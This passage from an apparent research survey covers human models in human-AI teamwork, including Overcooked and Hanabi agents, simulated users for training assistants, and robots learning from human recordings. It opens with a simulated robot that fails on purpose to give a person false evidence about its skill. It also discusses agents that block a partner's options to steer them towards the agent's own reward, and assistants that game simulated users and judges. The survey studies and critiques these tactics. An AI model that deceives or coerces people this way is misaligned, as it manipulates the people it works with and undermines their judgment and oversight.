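In a more troubling simulation, the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team did better if the person stepped in. The researchers gave the robot the option of failing on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot first reached for the fish can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with all three bottles before reaching for the glass, by which time the simulated person was likely to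 stop it.

Deliberately failing with three bottles loses the robot 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be at least 38 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to be trusted as much as possible. So more trust isn't always better, because people who trust an unreliable robot fail to intervene when they should.

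This work has not shown that the trick succeeds with real people. The simulation used the fitted model of trust, which assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. A person who notices that the robot drops bottles only on purpose will no longer react as the model predicts. A warning would be the obvious alternative, but the researchers explain that their arm could not speak.

### Learning to influence people from recordings

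The trust model covers only one way a robot can affect people. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) let an agent find its own ways of influencing a partner from recordings of people playing Overcooked together. *Offline* means the agent learns only from the recordings, without trying anything out on people or in a simulator.

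The recordings need not contain a single example of deliberate influence. In one game, a player changes plans and leaves a plate on the counter. In another, a player passes a plate that happens to be close by, picks it up and serves a soup. The agent estimates the value of an action from the value of the situation it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

If a situation with a plate beside the partner leads to a 20-point soup half the time, it is worth about 10 points. Putting a plate there must then be worth nearly as much, even if no recorded player did so to prompt a partner. In this way, the agent joins pieces of two games into a new plan. Hong and colleagues lower the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings, so that the agent doesn't favour plans that look good only because data is lacking.

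Their second method aims at lasting changes in the partner's strategy. The partner has a hidden strategy z, which may change at each step with probability P(z′ | s, a, z), where s is the state and a is the agent's action. Because this probability depends on the agent's action, the agent can plan to shift its partner's strategy. For example, to get its partner to cook tomatoes, the agent could block the way to the onions until the partner gives up on them. Once the agent infers that the strategy has changed, it can stop blocking and resume its own work.

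Hong and colleagues report that their agents steered people towards better performance, including in tasks the recorded players were not doing. In one such task, a soup counts double if the human partner delivers it, and in another, if it contains only tomatoes.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use influence without any human recordings. They first train a pool of machine teams, with a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something consequential soon afterwards. A second network compares the current game with the games of these teams and gives a probability p(m) that it resembles team m. If S(m) is the quality of that team on a scale from 0 to 1, the current game has the score

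Q(h) = Σₘ p(m) S(m)

The final agent earns a bonus in training whenever this score rises. Suppose the pool contains a weak team with a quality of 0.2 and a strong one with a quality of 0.9. If the probabilities move from 70% weak and 30% strong to 40% weak and 60% strong, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.62. The agent therefore learns to draw its partners towards the stronger team's way of playing.

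In a study with 30 people, ten played alone with an agent and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Each person or pair tried three agents in three kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than both rivals, GAMMA and the maximum-entropy agent, in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. With one person in a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, it scored 251 points, compared with 217 for the maximum-entropy agent and 174 for GAMMA. These scores don't show that the new agent changed how people played, because it also trained with different partners from its rivals.

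The network that recognises teams has the same weakness as the two-type example. Its probabilities always add up to 1 over the teams in the pool, so it will match a group of people to those teams even if the group plays like none of them. Sheng and Paleja warn that the pool may lack the kinds of cooperation that people would prefer, in which case the agent has no good pattern to steer towards.

### Whose goal does the influence serve?

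The case for influence is strongest when the agent and the person want the same thing and the agent can see something the person can't. For example, a nearby plate that the person can't see may save them both time. But the agent pursues the reward it was given, which may leave out what the person cares about.

In the tomato task, for example, a person who follows the ordinary rules, under which every soup is worth the same, makes no mistake by cooking onions. Their play counts as poor only because tomatoes are worth twice as much in the agent's reward. An agent can use the same technique to help a partner who has misunderstood the task or to override one who has different wishes, and the score rises in both cases. In the corridor example too, the team saves 16 steps when the agent stands firm, but the person makes all the detours. If people dislike being pushed around by a machine, the step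 count doesn't reflect it.

The methods also differ in how much choice they leave people. A person can ignore a plate on the counter, but blocking their way to the onions takes away an option, and a robot that drops bottles on purpose gives the person watching false evidence about what it can do. Designers could rule out the last two kinds of action, or penalize the agent for them, and accept a lower score.

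Errors in the human model also become more serious when an agent tries to change people's behaviour. A drone that misjudges a walker can keep its distance until it knows more. A robot that wrongly concludes that someone trusts it too much will start dropping things, even though the person may have been watching closely and ready to step in when it reached for the glass. An agent that tries to change people therefore needs a check on its model at least as much as one that only avoids them. None of the three influence methods uses a confidence estimate like that of Fisac and colleagues to decide when to leave people alone.

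### Steering the model instead of the person

Designers can also steer a human model, which raises none of these objections. By asking for a cook who waits for others to move first, or one who insists on tomatoes, they could prepare an agent for kinds of people who were rare in the recordings. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) introduces a method for this called MIMIC. A model that handles images and text, such as GPT-4o, takes eight recorded games at a time and writes a phrase about what sets each one apart. A second network learns to produce similar descriptions, in numerical form, from the last few moments of play. A third chooses actions based on the situation and the current description. The second network renews the description at regular intervals during a game, but a designer can write the first one.

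The researchers call these descriptions "inner speech", after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of how people guide their actions by talking to themselves. But the phrases are a language model's guesses, made without any record of what the players were thinking.

When paired with a proxy human in Overcooked, MIMIC averaged 152 points in Cramped Room and 228 in Asymmetric Advantages, compared with 116 and 216 for a clone of the same design without descriptions. A higher score shows that the imitator cooks better, but it doesn't necessarily behave more like a person. In a task where a robot arm pushes a box into position, a version of MIMIC tuned for variety reproduced more of the different ways people had done it than the plain clone did, and succeeded more often (72% against 66%). Part of the improvement may have little to do with language, because in one test on this task a version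 with random numbers in place of the descriptions also outperformed the plain clone.

Trivedi and colleagues tested steering only on the robot arm. They gave MIMIC written descriptions and had GPT-4o rate how well the resulting movements matched them. The average ratings were between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5. A language model had also written the descriptions, so the ratings mostly show that the system's movements are consistent with how such a model describes movement. We don't yet know whether a simulated cook generated from a description would resemble a real person with the same habits.

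## How can these failures be found before deployment?

Most developers first test an agent with a proxy human, a model that imitates people, because it is cheap to run and plays the same way every time. This test can be circular if the agent trained with a clone of people similar to those the proxy imitates. The clone and the proxy may make the same mistakes, and an agent that exploits those mistakes will do well both in training and in the test.

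In the earlier example of 20 meetings in a narrow passage, the team loses three steps to a collision, two to a detour by the agent and one to a detour by the partner. Suppose the clone and the proxy always step aside, but real people do so only a quarter of the time. An agent trained on the clone walks straight ahead and loses 20 steps with the proxy. A more careful agent that always makes the detour itself loses 40, so it looks worse. With real people, the first agent loses 50 steps and the careful one still loses 40. Playing more games with the proxy would only make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

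Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of GAMMA. They used a proxy human to compare agents trained with synthetic populations, but judged agents trained on a clone only by their games with people. In those games the human-aware agent beat several of its rivals. An agent trained on a clone may therefore play well with people, but a high score with a proxy can't show that it does.

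Tests with machine partners can be circular too. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery* and *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) both test agents with a separate population of partners, but the researchers produced it by the same procedure as the training partners. The agent may therefore have trained with partners much like the ones in the test. In *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing how agents work with strangers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several populations trained by the maximum-entropy method. The populations behaved much alike despite having different random seeds, settings and network designs.

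For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues keep their proxies on a server. Other researchers must register an experiment in advance and then get 1,000 games, so they can't keep adjusting an agent until it suits the proxies. But the human games released for training come from the same collection that trained the proxies, so the released games and the proxies may still share errors. The lowest score in the released two-player games is 13, so none of them shows a team losing all its lives. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies play like people by pairing them with clones, testing how well they predict recorded moves and comparing their style of play with the recordings, but these checks don't show how people would react to an agent with strange habits.

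### Choosing different test partners

*The Hanabi Challenge* proposed in 2019 that researchers test agents with a pool of unfamiliar partners who use varied strategies. It also recommended letting an agent see ten games played by its future teammates before playing with them. The proposal did not specify how to choose the partners in the pool.

Wang and colleagues fill it in two steps. First, they train candidates with private rewards, much as in hidden-utility self-play. Each candidate earns the ordinary reward plus bonuses or penalties for up to three kinds of event, such as picking up an onion. They also train an approximate best response to each candidate, and drop candidates that can't deliver a soup even with that partner. This leaves up to 194 candidates per kitchen.

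Next, they choose up to 30 of these for the test. Picking the candidates who behave most differently might seem sensible, but a partner who stands in a corner and one who wanders about empty-handed both need the agent to do all the cooking. The researchers therefore look for partners who require different responses. Let θᵢ list how often each kind of event happens when the best response to candidate i plays with that candidate. The diversity of a set of candidates is

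det K, where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

For two candidates whose lists are scaled to length 1, this value equals 1 − c², where c is the overlap between the lists. It is 0 if both candidates need the same response and 1 if the responses share no events. The researchers search for a set with a high value, then add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

Their score also allows for differences in the partners' ability. With partner μ, agent π scores

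V(π, μ) / V(BR(μ), μ)

An agent scores 0.75 if it earns 60 points with a slow partner when the best response would earn 80. It scores only 0.5 if it earns 100 with a skilled partner when the best response would earn 200. The second result would look better if we compared average rewards.

Wang and colleagues combine these scores by averaging the middle half and ignoring the highest and lowest quarters. This makes the result more stable but can hide serious failures. An agent that scored 0 with a fifth of its partners and 0.9 with all the others would get 0.9 overall. The researchers recommend also reporting the range of the middle half, but that leaves out the same failures. Anyone using the toolkit to look for failures needs to check the lowest scores too.

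The toolkit did reveal a weakness that average reward can hide. Relative to the best response, agents did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, and larger training populations helped less with the experts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the populations contained too few experts who played differently from one another. Adding unskilled partners, as Fictitious Co-Play does, wouldn't fix this.

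The choice of kitchen also matters. The training methods performed similarly in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and even self-play did well. Differences grew when the researchers added more recipes or made the cooks interact more often. Sheng and Paleja chose versions of the same two kitchens for their study with people because high scores there require coordination. But a kitchen that requires coordination can still be a poor test if most agents learn to coordinate in it.

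### Do the rankings match those from human games?

Wang and colleagues checked whether their test partners give the same results as people by ranking five training methods by their scores with 145 participants, and again by their scores with each kind of test partner. The table shows the rank correlation between the participant ranking and each test-partner ranking. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

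| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Proxy human | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first with self-play test partners ranked fourth with people. This is a reason to distrust rankings based on self-play partners, which are common in the field.

The evidence for ZSC-Eval itself is weaker. It did no better than the proxy human in Coordination Ring. The self-play agent also came last with every kind of test partner, as it did with people, so only the order of the other four methods could differ. If that order had been random, the correlation would have been at least 0.9 in one of every six cases and exactly 1 in one of every 24.

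ZSC-Eval may also favour hidden-utility self-play, which creates its training partners in nearly the same way as the toolkit creates its test partners. That method came first in 48% of the toolkit's comparisons in Overcooked. It also came first with people in Counter Circuit, so its success isn't just a product of the test. In Coordination Ring, however, it ranked second in the toolkit and third by people's scores.

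Designers must also decide which events the private rewards can cover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a thorough understanding of the task and that any list is likely to be incomplete. If the list omits tomatoes, for example, the test may not include a partner who insists on them.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) is a newer test suite for agents that adapt using their record of past play, without further training. It keeps some partners out of the training data and tests new teammates separately from new kitchens, which helps researchers see which of the two an agent can't handle. The kitchens come from OvercookedV2. Its designers, Gessler and colleagues, warn against relying on OvercookedV2 alone, because a research community can end up tailoring its methods to one game, as they believe happened with Hanabi.

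### Testing one situation at a time

Even with well-chosen partners, an average score can hide a failure that happens in only a few situations. In competitive games like Go, researchers have found such failures by training an opponent to look for them. This is harder in a cooperative game, because a partner free to do anything could block the serving hatch, and then no agent could deliver a soup.

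In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed *unit testing* from software engineering. Programmers list awkward inputs that a program might receive and write down the correct output for each. Knott and colleagues did the same for situations in the Overcooked kitchen, using three kinds of test.

| What is unusual | Example | The agent passes if it |
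|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A pot needs an onion, the partner is holding a dish, and the agent is best placed to help | Fetches the onion |
| The partner | The partner insists on delivering a soup, but the agent is in the way | Moves aside |
| The partner, recognisable only from memory | The partner has left the keyboard while a soup needs delivering | Takes over and delivers it |

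In the first kind of test, the right action is the same whoever the partner is. In the second, the right action depends on the partner, but the agent can choose it without remembering anything. The third requires memory, because a partner who has left and one who has paused to think look the same at any single moment.

The researchers first listed situations that might cause trouble and kept those where the right action would be obvious to a person. To find more, they then watched trained agents and played against them, often behaving oddly on purpose. Each test comes in several versions with small changes, such as a different starting square, because a trained agent may pass one version and fail the next. The score is the share of 50 runs that the agent passes.

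To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues tried them on a planning agent they had designed by hand. This *theory-of-mind* agent could take account of what its partner was probably trying to do. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with unusual partners and 75% of those requiring memory. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

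The same team designed the planner and the tests, so both may reflect the same idea of good play. The planner also had almost no memory, which suggests that an agent can pass some of the memory tests without it. Still, some of what the tests require is hard to dispute, such as that an agent should not keep blocking someone who is carrying a soup.

The strongest case for the tests comes from two kinds of human model that Knott and colleagues used as training partners: a clone of human players and a version of the planner with settings fitted to human games.

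| Measure | Clone | Fitted planner |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with unusual states | 21% | 81% |
| Tests with unusual partners | 45% | 74% |
| Tests requiring memory | 29% | 53% |
| Average reward with test partners | 71.8 | 77.7 |

The rewards differ by only 8%, so a designer who looked only at rewards would not have guessed that the clone failed almost four in five tests with unusual states. Agents trained with such a clone had a partner that often behaved badly in those states.

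### Which kinds of training made agents more robust?

Knott and colleagues then used the tests to compare several ways of training an agent. They also measured each agent's average reward with 20 test partners, half of them clones trained on held-out human data and half planners. The results below are averages over four new kitchens.

Starting practice rounds from situations in human games raised the pass rate in all but one combination of test type and training partner. But the average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners, so a designer who chose agents by reward would have missed the improvement.

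Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the pass rate and the reward, although the clones all learned from the same games and differed only in their random starting weights. Training with 20 planners made no difference or made things worse. The researchers suspect that the planners were so varied that the agent couldn't learn to work with all of them, and that a larger network and more training might help. In a separate comparison, results improved slowly as the number of planners rose to 500.

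A mixture of ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the unit tests as 20 clones but earned more reward. Knott and colleagues think it earned more mostly because the test partners were the same kind of mixture. All the extra reward came from one kitchen, Bottleneck, where the cooks have to share a narrow corridor. Without the unit tests, the mixture would have looked like a clear improvement.

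The 65% ceiling applies to agents from 2021, before most of the methods that vary partners or kitchens, and newer agents may do better. Later work supports varying the starting situations, which also improved cross-play in the experiments by Gessler and colleagues. The poor result with planners doesn't seem to apply to varied partners in general, since Fictitious Co-Play, published the same year, gained a great deal from partners of mixed skill, though with much longer training.

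Knott and colleagues say that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent is robust, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Their tests also leave out situations with more than one reasonable action. If the partner in the first example had empty hands, either an onion or a dish might be the right thing to fetch, depending on what the partner prefers. The tests are therefore better at finding clear mistakes than clashes between reasonable habits.

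### What do tests with people add?

Testing an agent with people avoids the circularity of testing it with proxies, and people can react in ways that nobody built into a model. But a person paired with a bad agent may do most of the work, which hides the agent's faults. Liang and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate each agent after playing with it.

The ratings sometimes showed a difference that the scores did not. In the harder of the two kitchens, the agent trained with partners that GAMMA generated from human recordings scored no higher than the human-aware agent, but people rated it more favourably. Participants also described what had annoyed them, such as agents that moved onions about for no apparent reason. Designers could turn such complaints into unit tests.

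Researchers can't count on an agent's score to reflect what people want. Players in Hanabi clearly preferred one of two agents whose scores did not differ significantly. In the study by Wang and colleagues, however, participants' rankings of the agents were generally consistent with the scores.

### One agent per person, or several?

The 2019 Overcooked study was between-subjects, so each person played with only one kind of agent. In a *within-subjects* study, each person plays with several agents, and researchers compare that person's results across them. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses this design, as do most of the recent studies in the table.

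| Study | Design | Participants | Partners per person | Recruited through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Between | 60 | One kind of agent | Mechanical Turk |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | Between | 23 with an agent, 36 in human pairs | One, for 20 rounds | Mechanical Turk |
| Liang and colleagues | Within | 80 | Nine agents | Prolific |
| *Improving Human-AI Coordination* | Within | 40 | Six agents | Prolific |
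| Wang and colleagues | Within | 145 | Seven agents in each of two kitchens | A university |

The within-subjects design is more precise because differences in skill between people cancel out. Suppose that players' average scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, and that one player's scores vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 30. If 60 people are split into three groups, the standard error of the difference between two agents is

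√(2 × (40² + 30²) / 20) ≈ 15.8 points

If all 60 play one round with each agent, it is

√(2 × 30² / 60) ≈ 5.5 points

The between-subjects study would need about 500 people to be as precise.

The drawback is that people carry over what they learned with one agent to the next. Researchers randomise the order so that no agent always comes last, when participants have had the most practice. Randomising doesn't help them study how people get used to one agent, though. A slow change like the shift in deliveries that McDonald and Gonzalez found would be hard to see in a study that changes the agent every minute.

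Researchers also need to test more than one version of each agent, since training an agent twice with the same method can produce different habits. Liang and colleagues trained each agent five times and picked one of the five versions at random for each game, which made a method less likely to win because of one lucky training run. The 2025 study did the same.

### Who is missing from these studies?

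Liang and colleagues caution that people who sign up for Prolific may not represent the wider population. Wang and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 35 through a university, and almost half had played the original video game. In both studies a round lasted about a minute. The results therefore apply better to first encounters with fairly young or computer-literate players than to months of use by someone such as an elderly person with a household robot.

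The technology can also affect the results. In many online studies the game runs on a server, so every key press has to travel there before the screen responds. McDonald and Gonzalez warn that this delay can make fast games unusable for people with slow connections. A shorter delay could make a quick player look slow, and researchers might mistake the connection's effect for human behaviour.

Researchers also exclude some of the people who would be most useful for finding failures. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded participants who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time or who left the web page for 90% of a round. These exclusions and other losses reduced the group that played with the agent from 29 people to 23. Such rules make sense for measuring ordinary teamwork, but real users also answer the phone or walk away, and excluding those games will make an agent that can't cope with this look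 better.

Even without exclusions, a study of ordinary size will miss most rare failures. If an agent fails badly in one game out of 1,000, the chance of seeing no such failure in n games is 0.999ⁿ, which is 92% for 80 games. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3,000 games. Yet if 100,000 people each played one game a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day.

When Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness with real players, people differed so much that the researchers could learn little without a huge sample, so they turned to unit tests. A unit test can start every run at the moment a partner leaves the keyboard just as a soup is ready, which might never happen in a study with people.

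## Do the findings hold for language-model assistants and robots?

An AI assistant that talks with people faces the same problem as a cook in Overcooked. Its best reply depends on what the person will do next, and developers can't have a person take part in every practice conversation, so they often have one language model play the user while they train or score another as the assistant. This *simulated user* is a human model in the sense used so far.

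However, developers usually simulate a user by telling a model trained to be a helpful assistant to act like a person with a certain goal. Such a model has learned from a great deal of human writing, but it is not a clone, because nobody trained it specifically to predict what people type to an assistant.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a simulated user to correct a common weakness of assistants. Standard training rewards each reply by itself, so a model that gets a vague request tends to guess what the person wants and write a full answer. Asking a question might save several rounds of corrections, but it earns little reward at the time. Their method instead rewards a reply, m, for the conversation that follows it:

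MR(m) = E[ R(conversation so far, m, later turns) ]

where E is the average over the ways the conversation could continue. To estimate it, the program lets GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user for the next two turns. It does this three times for each candidate reply and averages the rewards. The reward for a conversation is

R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement score

In the writing task, the task score measures how closely the final document resembles a real article. The simulated user sees the article and treats it as the goal, but has instructions to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another language model assigns the engagement score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

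Wu and colleagues used these rewards to rank replies in 500 simulated conversations each for writing, coding and mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-ranked replies, then continued its training on new simulated conversations. They compared the trained model with the original model, run with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions.

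With simulated users, the trained model solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model. Its code passed the tests in 13% of cases, against 11%, and its documents scored 36.8 for similarity, against 35.0. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5%. Engagement rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in the writing task, but the model had been rewarded for engagement in training.

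In the study with people, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, and at that size the difference is only borderline significant. Users of the trained model also finished 10.4% faster than users of the original model and 15.6% faster than users of the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions.

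The trained model had a milder version of the same fault, and one participant complained about having to repeat information. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%.

This study supports training with a simulated user, but it can't show how realistic that user has to be, because the trained assistants all practised with the same one.

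### Real and simulated users on the same tasks

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which a user and an agent share a workspace and either can act at any time. Together they plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. GPT-4o simulates the user and is given information, hidden from the agent, about what the user wants. In sessions with real users, 99 people worked with an agent, also running on GPT-4o, that chose at each step whether to act, send a message or wait.

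With simulated users, the collaborative agent produced better results than an agent working alone, but only among sessions that produced a result within 30 steps. In travel planning, the collaborative agent delivered a plan in 73.5% of sessions, and those plans had an average quality of 0.667 out of 1. The agent working alone delivered a plan in 87.3% of sessions, with an average quality of 0.591. If a missing plan counts as zero, the averages are 0.49 for the collaborative agent and 0.52 for the agent working alone. Counting missing results as zero also puts the agent working alone ahead in data analysis, but not in the writing task.

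Real users got a result every time, which Shao and colleagues attribute to people making sure the task was finished. The tests with simulated users had therefore made teams look less likely to finish than they were. Real users preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86% of travel sessions, 74% of data sessions and 66% of writing sessions, though they may have favoured it because they had helped to make it.

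Shao and colleagues then annotated 150 sessions with real users and 150 with simulated users for 26 types of failure, which they grouped into five categories. A session could contain several.

| Failure | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, such as not reporting progress | 65% | 80% |
| Awareness of the situation, such as ignoring earlier messages | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | 39% | 43% |
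| Awareness of the tools and their limits | 28% | 13% |
| Adapting to the individual user | 16% | 11% |

The categories have the same order in both columns, and the rank correlation across the detailed types was 0.80, so simulated users seem useful for identifying which failures are common. They are less reliable for estimating how often each failure occurs, since failures involving tools were more than twice as common with real users. The researchers based their list of failures on the sessions with people, so it could miss problems that arise only in simulation.

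### How simulated users differ from people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce. The largest in this report is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026). They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people do so, with the same instructions and agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users.

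The simulated customers were too patient and too clear. They gave most of their information at the start, expressed little real uncertainty and rarely became frustrated. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to try something else without objecting. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated customers also rated the conversations more favourably. For example, GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher than people's by 55% of the scale.

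Zhou and colleagues scored each type of behaviour by how often it occurred. If M is the frequency among simulated users and H the frequency among people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people express uncertainty in 30% of their messages and simulated users do so in 10%, the score is 50. Equal frequencies would give 100. The table shows the average scores for four kinds of behaviour and an overall index that also covers ratings and the agent's success rate. The top row compares groups of people with one another.

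| Who plays the customer | Style | Sharing information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index of the simulated users, but more capable models were not reliably more realistic. The scores compare averages, so they can miss a lack of variety. A simulated user that always showed average politeness would get a perfect score for politeness, although real customers range from friendly to rude.

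Unrealistic behaviour didn't always distort the results by much. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each group. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rates differed from those with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, while the rates for different groups of people differed from each other by 8.1. But the people were paid participants playing customers. Someone whose own flight had been cancelled might be less patient, so the gap between GPT-4o and real customers may be larger.

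The study used a single agent, so it can't show whether simulated users would rank several assistants in the wrong order.

### When only the simulated user changes

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran the experiment that *CollabLLM* left out. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Three of the four simulated users were a language model instructed to role-play. The first had only those instructions, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third received a persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was the same underlying model, further trained on people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. This *fine-tuned user* is close to a behavioural clone.

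The table shows the scores, out of 100, that judges gave each assistant for its conversations with two of the simulated users. The last column shows scores from WildBench, a set of real requests for which a separate group of AI judges scores each answer using a checklist.

| Assistant's training partner | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | WildBench items satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
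| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% |
| Role-playing user, real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% |
| Role-playing user with persona | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% |

The ranking of the assistants depends on which simulated user they are tested with. All four trained assistants look about equally good with the role-playing user, but they clearly differ with the fine-tuned user, and their order then matches their order on WildBench. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because WildBench and the fine-tuned user's training data both come from WildChat.

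Suh and colleagues then tested three of the assistants with 283 people, who saw replies from two of them side by side and chose one at each turn. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and over the one trained with the plain role-playing user 57.3% of the time. They chose the assistant trained with the role-playing user over the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, so that training apparently did not make people prefer it, despite a gain of 20 points with its training partner.

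This is the clearest evidence outside games that human data can produce a better training partner. The advantage is modest, though, and the study with people covered only writing tasks. The assistant had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the effect could be larger or smaller in those models.

On WildBench, the gain was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, where a good answer depends on what the person wants. Mathematics and coding showed no significant difference. A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned model did.

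As in the kitchen, the effects of likeness to people and variety are hard to separate. Adding personas produced more than half as much improvement on WildBench as the fine-tuned user did. The fine-tuned user may have helped partly by exposing the assistant to a wider range of messages. Suh and colleagues did not test a role-playing user that was as varied as real people but behaved unrealistically.

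Their result also seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8B had also learned from WildChat users, but Zhou and colleagues' index ranked it below most of the role-playing models in their main comparison. This may be because UserLM-8B is smaller than the fine-tuned user in the main experiment, and because an airline customer with detailed instructions is unlike most people who chat with an assistant. A model of people may be useful only for the kind of conversation it learned from. A simulated user with a high realism score also may not be a good training partner, as Jiang and colleagues found with simulated drivers.

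### Does training teach the assistant to please?

An assistant can earn a high score by exploiting its simulated user, as an agent in a game can exploit a clone's mistakes. The assistant trained with the role-playing user seems to have done something like this, because its 20-point gain disappeared when it worked with people.

The judges may also be part of the problem. When this assistant talked with the fine-tuned user, the same judges that had scored it during training still rated it 12 points higher than before training, yet people saw no improvement. On WildBench, with different judges, it beat the untrained assistant only 55.4% of the time. It may therefore have learned what the judges liked as well as how to handle one kind of user. However, the people in the study had different tasks, so this is an inference from several results, and Suh and colleagues did not test it directly.

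It is harder to tell whether the assistants helped people or only pleased them. The participants chose the reply they preferred, and some said they chose it for its length or bold headings. Nobody checked whether the text later achieved its purpose, such as whether a personal statement got its writer into a course. The *CollabLLM* study measured time as well as ratings, and one participant complained that the model before the new training agreed with almost everything. So there is no evidence here that training with simulated users makes assistants more flattering. But simulated users rate conversations too generously and rarely object to mistakes, so rewards based on their responses would do little to correct a fault that annoys real people.

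### Robots that have to wait, yield or follow a gesture

Robots can also learn to work with people without a separate human model. In *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an operator controls a two-armed robot while another person works at the same table. The robot learns to copy the operator, who reacts to the other person. The dataset contains 10,563 recordings of 60 tasks, about 164 hours.

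Song and colleagues used six of the tasks to train two general robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For four tasks, they also trained the models on recordings made without the other person. Both sets had about 200 recordings per task, and they tested every trained model 20 times on each task.

The robot failed in different ways depending on how the work was shared. When it had to take turns with a person, as in cleaning a shelf, it often started too early. When they worked side by side, it collided with the person, and when the person pointed at an object, it sometimes chose a different one. Recordings with people reduced collisions the most. They made no difference when the robot had to fetch a donut, because the written instruction already specified which one.

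After training with people, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of trials when sorting waste beside a person and 85% when packing boxes. It drew back all 92 times the person's arm entered its workspace, while GR00T N1.6 did so 89% of the time in one task and 95% in the other. If the 92 situations were independent, π0.5's true collision rate could still be about 3%.

Having a person in the recordings was not enough. In an early version of the waste task, operators stopped the robot in place when the person came close, and the trained robot often collided with people. It learned to avoid people only after operators began pulling its arms back. In another early version, the person always pointed straight away, and the robot learned to act without waiting for the gesture. When the researchers varied the delay before the gesture up to 30 seconds, the robot learned to wait and could do so for up to four minutes.

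The robot could also wait too long. When trained only on recordings with people, it never put the bread away if nobody was there to point. Training on recordings with and without people solved this, and the combined model had the highest success rate in both situations. This resembles GAMMA's results in the kitchen, where a mixture of human and synthetic data worked best.

When a new person with a different build replaced the original person, the robot's average success rate fell from 75.8% to 64.2%, and it missed more gestures. All the recordings come from one laboratory and feature ten employees of the researchers' institution.

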